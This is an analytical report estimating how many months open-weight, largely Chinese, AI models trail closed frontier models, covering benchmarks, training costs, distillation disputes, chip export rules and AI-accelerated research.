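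The second row comes from a study by the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured task length by the time a human would need, and found that the length of task models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lagged the closed leaders by the same 5.7 months, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

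*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

Their figure looks longer than AISI's lower estimate partly because they counted to October. Claude Mythos Preview, the first closed model above 160, went to selected partners on 7 April. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the lag when it came out was at most four and a half months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and put the interval at about five months. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their figure is in line with the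 independent ones.

AISI's July result came too early to show whether open-weight developers could match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they had. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Mythos 5 came out. If Mythos Preview was already as good on these ranges, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, so the lag in this field fell between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stopped falling.

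All these comparisons give each model a similar amount of computing, but attackers have a budget in dollars. AISI estimates that a range attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could try V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt. More computing can help a great deal. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million took GPT-5.3 Codex from three-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, which is worth about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. But more computing doesn't help with a step the model cannot do at all, and GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of the 32-step attack.

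A model several months behind can still do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Furniture assembly and long tasks

Epoch AI also tests whether models can reason about pictures of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If progress was even, seven months equals 36 percentage points, so open-weight models would have scored about 44% when the best model scored 80%. The test uses only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture. If each photo counts as one question, chance alone could easily move a score near 50% by 6 points, which is more than a month of progress.

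Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, made the shortest recent estimate on a private test. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task models can complete. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. METR itself had measured a longer lag in one case, when it found the November 2025 version of Kimi K2 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old. METR has tested few Chinese models, so a trend line fitted to its data depends heavily on each of them.

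### Running a model at home

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. The memory needed just to hold a model's parameters is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Even when compressed to four bits each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, while the consumer graphics card with the most memory in 2025 had 32 gigabytes. Someone who wants to run a model as capable as V3 on one such card has to wait until a developer gets similar results from a model about a tenth of the size.

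Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer reach a given level of performance within a year of the frontier. It estimated at the time that open-weight models of any size took about three months. Very roughly, then, an ability could be downloaded after three months and run on a home computer within another nine.

Small models may owe more of their scores to training toward public tests. If so, they take longer to match the older leading models in real use than the scores suggest. The consumer lag matters most to people who need to keep data on their own machine or don't want to leave records with a hosting company. Anyone willing to rent a server can use the larger models as soon as their weights are released.

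## Why followers catch up and what slows them

A home computer can run a model with last year's abilities because developers keep getting the same performance out of less computation. The same progress makes such a model cheaper to train, so a company that could not afford to be first can afford to catch up later.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better methods and data reduce the number of operations a model needs.

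The gain from hardware is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates it at a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 1.3.

The gain from methods and data is larger and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Earlier estimates tend to be lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the necessary pretraining computation halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. That study measured only pretraining, whereas Ho also tries to account for post-training.

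MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. For each of many score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, its author found the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them. This measures catching up directly, but the 60-fold figure is an average that depends on subjective weights for the levels.

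Suppose reaching some level costs $100 million today, and hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year:

| Yearly gain from methods and data | Combined yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | $34 million | $11 million |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | $22 million | $5 million |
| 10-fold | 14.9-fold | $6.7 million | $450,000 |
| 50-fold | 74.5-fold | $1.3 million | $18,000 |

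GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 provide a rough check. GPT-4's final training run cost about $78 million at rental prices, and DeepSeek-V3's cost $5.6 million 21 months later. The cost fell 4.5-fold a year, the same rate as in the second row. V3 was also the better model, so the cost of matching GPT-4 probably fell faster.

The estimates are so uncertain because few developers disclose how much computation they use, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. A line fitted to three or four AI models can have almost any slope, and Ho mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year. More complex statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to one critic, that assumption could make the estimate in one of Ho's own papers as much as nine times too high.

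The price of using a model is a different quantity, although people often cite it as evidence about training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that more efficient algorithms account for about threefold of that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the threefold figure with two others, from Epoch AI and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and notes that all three imply halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is about running models and another is Amodei's guess.

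### How a smaller budget becomes a lag

Cheaper training helps a follower reach old levels, but it does not help it take the lead, because the leader can use the same chips and methods with a larger budget. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, and the follower's budget for a training run grows by a factor *b*, the follower can afford the leader's current level after

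lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(*g* × *b*)

With *g* at 14.9, as in the table's third row, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs ten months to match the leader's current model if its own budget never grows. It needs seven months if both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the cost of frontier training runs. By then the leader is seven months ahead again. The lag stays the same for as long as the ratio between the budgets does.

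The lag is much less uncertain than the cost. Over Ho's whole range, it falls only from twelve months at twofold to five months at 50-fold. Seven months is also about how long the leaders take to gain 8 points on the ECI, which was the average gap in early 2026. This agreement is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the follower learns every method immediately, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio between their budgets.

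It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small runs and large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To get the same result, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in computation makes the saving 2.6 times as large.

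If a new method behaves like this, a leader with ten times the follower's computation benefits more from it, even if both adopt it on the same day. But none of the experiments exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of what DeepSeek-V3's training needed, so the pattern may not hold at current sizes.

A company with a tenth of the leader's computing therefore has to use it far more efficiently. A gap this large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, also by Ho, considers three ways to gain that efficiency. Ho asks whether each one helps the follower much more than the leader, because if both gain equally, the gap stays tenfold.

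### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to use computing power efficiently. DeepSeek, for instance, reduced the memory a model needs for long texts and devised a reinforcement learning algorithm that requires less computation. A follower may also be more willing to try an untested design, because its training runs are smaller and so a failed one costs less.

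The leader, however, has the large amount of computing needed to test whether a method works at scale, and can pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, the rules for predicting how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Even if these discoveries did not need much computing, companies that had plenty of it made them first. Ho therefore expects the leaders to invent faster, if anything.

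Moonshot credits its own inventions for Kimi K3's improvement. Huang Zhenxin, who heads its enterprise business, told reporters on 21 July that the improvement came mainly from an original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). K3 is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Other changes affect how it handles long texts and how information passes between its layers. Moonshot says these structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Huang also said that a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, lets the model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as was previously possible from 40 trillion.

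These figures are believable, but they don't imply that Moonshot invents faster than its rivals. K2 came out in July 2025, so the 2.5-fold gain took a year, which is near the bottom of Ho's range for the whole field. If the optimizer's twofold gain comes on top of that, the total is fivefold, still below his central estimate. Huang also said that Moonshot publishes its core technology, so the American companies can use it too.

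### Copying ideas

Followers can also learn what works from papers, new employees, or conversations between researchers. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends. Chinese developers share more openly and build on each other's published models. Lambert considers this an advantage because a good method can spread quickly among them, and thinks American companies can do little to match it.

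But ideas and people move in both directions. A leader can read a follower's papers and examine its open-weight models, while the leaders' best methods often remain secret. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities and small companies for the leaders. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Higher pay is probably one reason.

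Economists have found large benefits from other companies' research in many industries, though smaller than a follower would need here. Ho cites a study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. This is only a loose comparison, because market value does not measure computing efficiency.

Followers that copy a method also have to pay for experiments of their own, as the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. A method that works in the leader's model may need different settings in another design, or may interfere with something the follower already uses. Suppose a leader tests 20 ideas at $5 million each and finds two that work. A follower that hears which two they are avoids $90 million of failed experiments, but may still have to spend $10 million making both work in its own model. If its research budget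 is a tenth of the leader's, it has spent the same share of that budget as the leader did, and has learned only what the leader already knew.

### Learning from the leader's models

The third route is distillation, which Ho finds the most promising of the three because the follower benefits from an expensive model without paying to train it.

In an early experiment, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which is appropriate when one company trains the original model and another copies it.

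The most useful recent evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from R1. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME (mathematics contest) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
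| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest Qwen model came within ten points of R1 on every test, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, 21 times as many. Smaller models fell much further behind, but the gap varied by test. The 7-billion-parameter model trailed R1 by less than 5 points on MATH but by more than 22 on GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, so the smallest model's 33.8% is not far above chance, even though it scored 84% on MATH.

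Ho compared these scores with the computation normally needed to reach them. Distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to how much computation distillation saves for abilities in general.

There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

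Distillation doesn't need much data. The Qwen models learned from about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 3,700 times as many tokens.

Distillation also has limits that more data would not remove. Ho would be surprised if a model could match a broad range of its teacher's abilities at a hundredth of the size. A leader can keep its best model private or offer it only to selected customers. A model also has to learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so a follower still needs its own training tasks and the computing power to run them. Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open-weight developers have kept up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training.

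Ho guesses, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing by a factor of several but doesn't close it. He thinks adding the other two routes probably wouldn't close it either, but he doesn't rule out that it could, particularly if someone makes another discovery as important as reasoning models. In the earlier calculation, a threefold saving that only the follower gets would cut its lag from seven months to just under four. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI, about five months, is between those two figures, but the calculation is too rough to show how much distillation helped K3.

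### Accusations of distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that train on a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It said the three companies mostly sought help with reasoning, coding and using software tools, and that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

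In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects the figures and cautions that nobody has independently verified them. The last column of the table below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Lambert suggested and Ho used for MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
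|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

If these counts are right, three of the companies had many times more material than the 4 billion tokens that trained the Qwen models. DeepSeek had less than half of that 4 billion, so its use of Claude can explain little of its progress unless Anthropic missed most of that use or the grading was unusually valuable.

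Anthropic's announcement includes no reply from the three companies, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. It argued that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges cannot establish that, because it doesn't measure how well the companies' models would have done without them.

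The argument intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale. China rejected the claims and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Huang had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who attacked K3's open release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance, 李 reports.

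A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output.

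Xian makes a good point against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's announcement, including three days in June before Anthropic withdrew it. That is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But distillation can happen in post-training, which may be brief. DeepSeek added reasoning to V3 in only about ten days. The timing also doesn't rule out earlier Claude models, which Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of using.

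In September, the US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) made the broader claim that distillation is the core of the development strategy at Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. It says distillation makes frontier models significantly faster and cheaper to develop. The advisory refers to "billions of tokens", which could be enough to shape a model's post-training. But pretraining takes trillions, so the companies would still have to pay for it.

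Then, on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link.

Together, the accusations make it likely that several Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs, but how many months this saved them is unknown. SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, accepts that Chinese engineers have made genuine advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

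### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test

佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in late October, the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. If the theory were right, Chinese developers should stall when leaders make distillation harder. Some observers thought this had happened, because Chinese developers had released few notable models in the two months or so after K3, while Anthropic was strengthening its defences.

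It is weak evidence, because K3.1 Pro was built from K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further post-training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned from American models. Moonshot could also have reused outputs it had collected earlier, and no outsider knows how well the new defences worked.

Artificial Analysis tested both versions:

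| Test | Skill | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Software security | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt | Physics | 23% | 25% |

The large gains are all in tasks where a model takes many steps and can check its work. We would expect this from reinforcement learning, which does not require a stronger model to imitate. But Anthropic said Moonshot had tried to learn coding and tool use from Claude, so the pattern also fits imitation.

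K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot could improve an existing model a great deal in about three months despite the tighter defences. A better test of those defences would be a model whose pretraining and post-training both began after the change, preferably with a record of where its training data came from.

### What a shortage of computing costs

A follower has to divide a small supply of chips between research and customers. Within 48 hours of K3's launch, demand had nearly reached the capacity of Moonshot's computers. The company stopped accepting new subscribers so that existing ones could keep using the model, and so gave up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

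Ho guesses, without much confidence, that the computing gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability has stayed fairly steady. He thinks the computing gap could widen in the next few years as American companies build much larger data centres and export rules limit China's supply of chips. AI might give the leaders a further advantage, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to help with research. The gap in ability could then grow even if the computing gap did not.

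As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, developers also gain an advantage from seeing how customers use their models in real jobs. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could pull ahead, because people do so much of their daily work with those companies' products.

Lambert also does not expect limits on distillation to decide the balance between open and closed models. He thinks funding matters more, and that Chinese open-weight developers could start to struggle to raise it as early as late 2026. The effect on their models would appear three to nine months later, since a developer that loses funding can still release models it has already paid to train.

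## Forecasts of the lag and how they have fared

One forecast of the lag gave a specific date, which has now passed. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026) plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December. Dborin founded Doubleword, a company with an interest in open models.

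On that day Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. That estimate used the Progress Index, so it does not directly test a forecast based on the Intelligence Index. But the forecast almost certainly failed on the Intelligence Index too. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth on that index, with 55 points. Franzen reported that it had passed the other leading open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the models still ahead of it were closed.

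Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can't settle the matter more precisely. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis, but only about 44 in October, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). The score fell because the tests had changed. Comparing K3's July score with K3.1 Pro's October score would make Moonshot's newer model look slightly worse, when it scored about 11 points higher than K3 on the October version.

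Dborin offered the date partly as a joke and gave the main reason to doubt it in the same article. Repeating the calculation on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag had grown moderately on most of them. The big exception was coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. Much of the decline on the combined index therefore probably came from coding, and by mid-2026 little of the coding lag remained.

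The straight line was also a poor choice of curve. Continued past 3 December, it would put open-weight models ahead by a steadily growing margin, but copying and distillation work only on existing models, so they help a follower less as it catches up. In July scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the Intelligence Index, because its scores cannot go above 100, and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. The same analyst's trend lines on the ECI never cross. These projections compare countries rather than open and closed models, but they show that a forecast crossover can easily shift by a year or drop out of the forecast altogether.

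### When Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's level

scaling01 made a more careful forecast in July, with a fixed target and a range of dates. The target was an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, and the lags count from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave the model to selected partners.

| Trend | Central date | 90% range | Lag behind Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 – 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |
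| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 – 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |
| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 – 18 June 2027 | 11 months |

scaling01 fitted the companies separately because one of them might be improving faster than the national trend. Z.ai had been gaining 16.2 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic had been gaining 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview.

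The ranges are too narrow because they treat the target, Mythos Preview's score, as exact. That score is an estimate with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, the central date would be early October 2026 for a target of 158 and early May 2027 for a target of 166.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Epoch AI does not appear to have published an ECI for it, so for now we can check the forecast only roughly. K3's latest ECI is 157.3. If Moonshot kept to its usual pace of improvement in the 99 days between announcing K3 and K3.1 Pro, the new model would score 3.7 points higher, at 161.0, which is exactly the target. Starting from scaling01's July estimate of 155.5 for K3, the same calculation gives 159.3.

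The Progress Index suggests that K3.1 Pro reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro's score on the index, so Fable 5 must have scored lower, and scaling01 put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. K3.1 Pro also performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated cyberattacks.

Some evidence points to a lower ECI, though. K3 did better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI, and K3.1 Pro improved mostly at agent tasks, with small gains in physics and scientific programming. It also does badly on sudo L7, a 60-task test of engineering judgement in which agents have to navigate unfamiliar systems, choose a design and notice hidden risks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports a score of 16.7% for K3.1 Pro and 32.2% for Fable 5.1, although the two are level on the Progress Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%,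 so this weakness is not limited to Chinese models.

If K3.1 Pro has an ECI of 161, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in 199 days, or 6.5 months, two weeks before the earliest date in the forecast's range. If its score is lower, Moonshot still has until late February before the forecast fails. Matching Mythos Preview would still leave Moonshot behind the leaders. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the ECI frontier, they would have gained 7 or 8 points in those 199 days.

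### What another halving would require

Cloutier and colleagues found that the time to catch up halved from one period to the next, reaching 4.8 months for agents. One more halving would make it 2.4 months. The leaders gain about 2.8 ECI points in that time, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores, so a follower that close would often be statistically tied with the leader when it released a model.

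A rival pretraining a new model would also have to start before the leader's release, because the three-month training run in Epoch AI's example alone takes longer than 73 days. Post-training an existing model can be quicker, as DeepSeek showed with R1, but K3.1 Pro used K3's pretraining and still came out 99 days after K3. Another halving is therefore plausible mainly for advances in post-training, and only for followers that already have a strong base model.

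One case may already contradict the forecast that the lag will keep halving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public record can be read as showing a jump in ability with Mythos. If a new period began when the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, an open-weight model had to match it by 21 August for the lag to halve again. Among the models Raschka discusses, the first to pass Fable 5 was K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, 148 days later. That lag of 4.9 months is almost the same as the previous period's 4.8.

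This is a single case, and nobody agreed on the starting point beforehand. A fair test would name the leader and the benchmarks before any follower matched them, and would include private tests. A match within two or three months would support another halving of the lag. If followers again needed four to six months, the simplest reading would be that the lag fell until about 2025 and then levelled off.

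### Chips in foreign data centres

Chinese developers have been able to use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

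Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot is always three months behind on the day it releases a model:

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |

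With fewer chips, the models would probably also be further behind on release day. In the earlier formula, better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a fixed capability 14.9-fold a year. If both budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is seven months behind. With a twentieth, it is about nine months behind, so losing half its computing power sets the follower back about two more months.

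Money would not solve this problem if the licences were refused. Huxiu cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by August, up from $300 million in June, and could reach $2 billion by the end of the year. The company will need chips for both the larger flagship model and the cheaper, faster model it plans.

Even before this rule, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It quoted Tang Jie, chief executive of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), as saying that the gap might be widening. But Epoch AI expected Chinese companies to keep getting access to chips through smuggling and cloud rental, and thought China's own chipmakers were more likely to catch up in the longer run. The rule addresses only cloud rental, and its effect depends on how many licences the US government grants and how well it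 can trace who uses a data centre. Most models released this winter will have been trained before the rule took effect, so lags measured in the next few months will be weak evidence of whether it works.

### AI that speeds up its makers' research

The other factor that could break the trend is already affecting at least one leading company. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

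The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, by this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

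METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that its rivals don't yet know some of what makes it faster.

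The effect on individual researchers would have to be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power, which AI has not accelerated much. To double the total rate of progress, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that finding methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments:

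speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing for experiments grows as before, doubling or tripling this speed takes four to nine times as much labour. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about tenfold. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, but that is only their impression.

Such a speed-up would lengthen leads if followers did not share it. Take a leader that is 7 ECI points ahead of a follower, and suppose both have been gaining 14 points a year, so that the lag is six months. Then the leader speeds up, and the follower does not:

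| Leader's new pace | Gap after one year | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.4 times | 12.6 points | 7.7 months | 10.8 months |
| 1.9 times | 19.6 points | 8.8 months | 16.8 months |
| 2.8 times | 32.2 points | 9.9 months | 27.6 months |

METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, a year ago. If followers had kept their old pace, they would now be almost nine months behind Anthropic. But K3 was about five months behind on the ECI in July, and K3.1 Pro was two months behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out.

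This is partly because some of Anthropic's progress is still private. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and lags measured between releases exclude them. It is also partly because followers have sped up. scaling01 found that the fastest Chinese developers had been gaining more quickly than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about August to October 2025, though that index favours the Chinese developers' strongest skills.

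AI tools can help followers in the same way they help leaders. Moonshot's researchers have K3, which matches Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. Such code makes experiments run faster, and every other developer can get the same help because K3's weights are published. If both sides speed up equally, the lag in months should shrink. In the earlier formula, better methods cut costs tenfold each year, and cheaper chips cut them further. If better methods instead cut costs a hundredfold each year for everyone, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 4.4 months behind instead of seven. The follower would still have a tenth of the computing power, but the leader would have passed any given level more recently.

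However, the leaders and their rivals are unlikely to benefit equally, because the leaders can use their best models before anyone else and can afford to run many more copies. This makes longer leads more likely than shorter ones over the next year or two, and the forward-looking lag would grow first.

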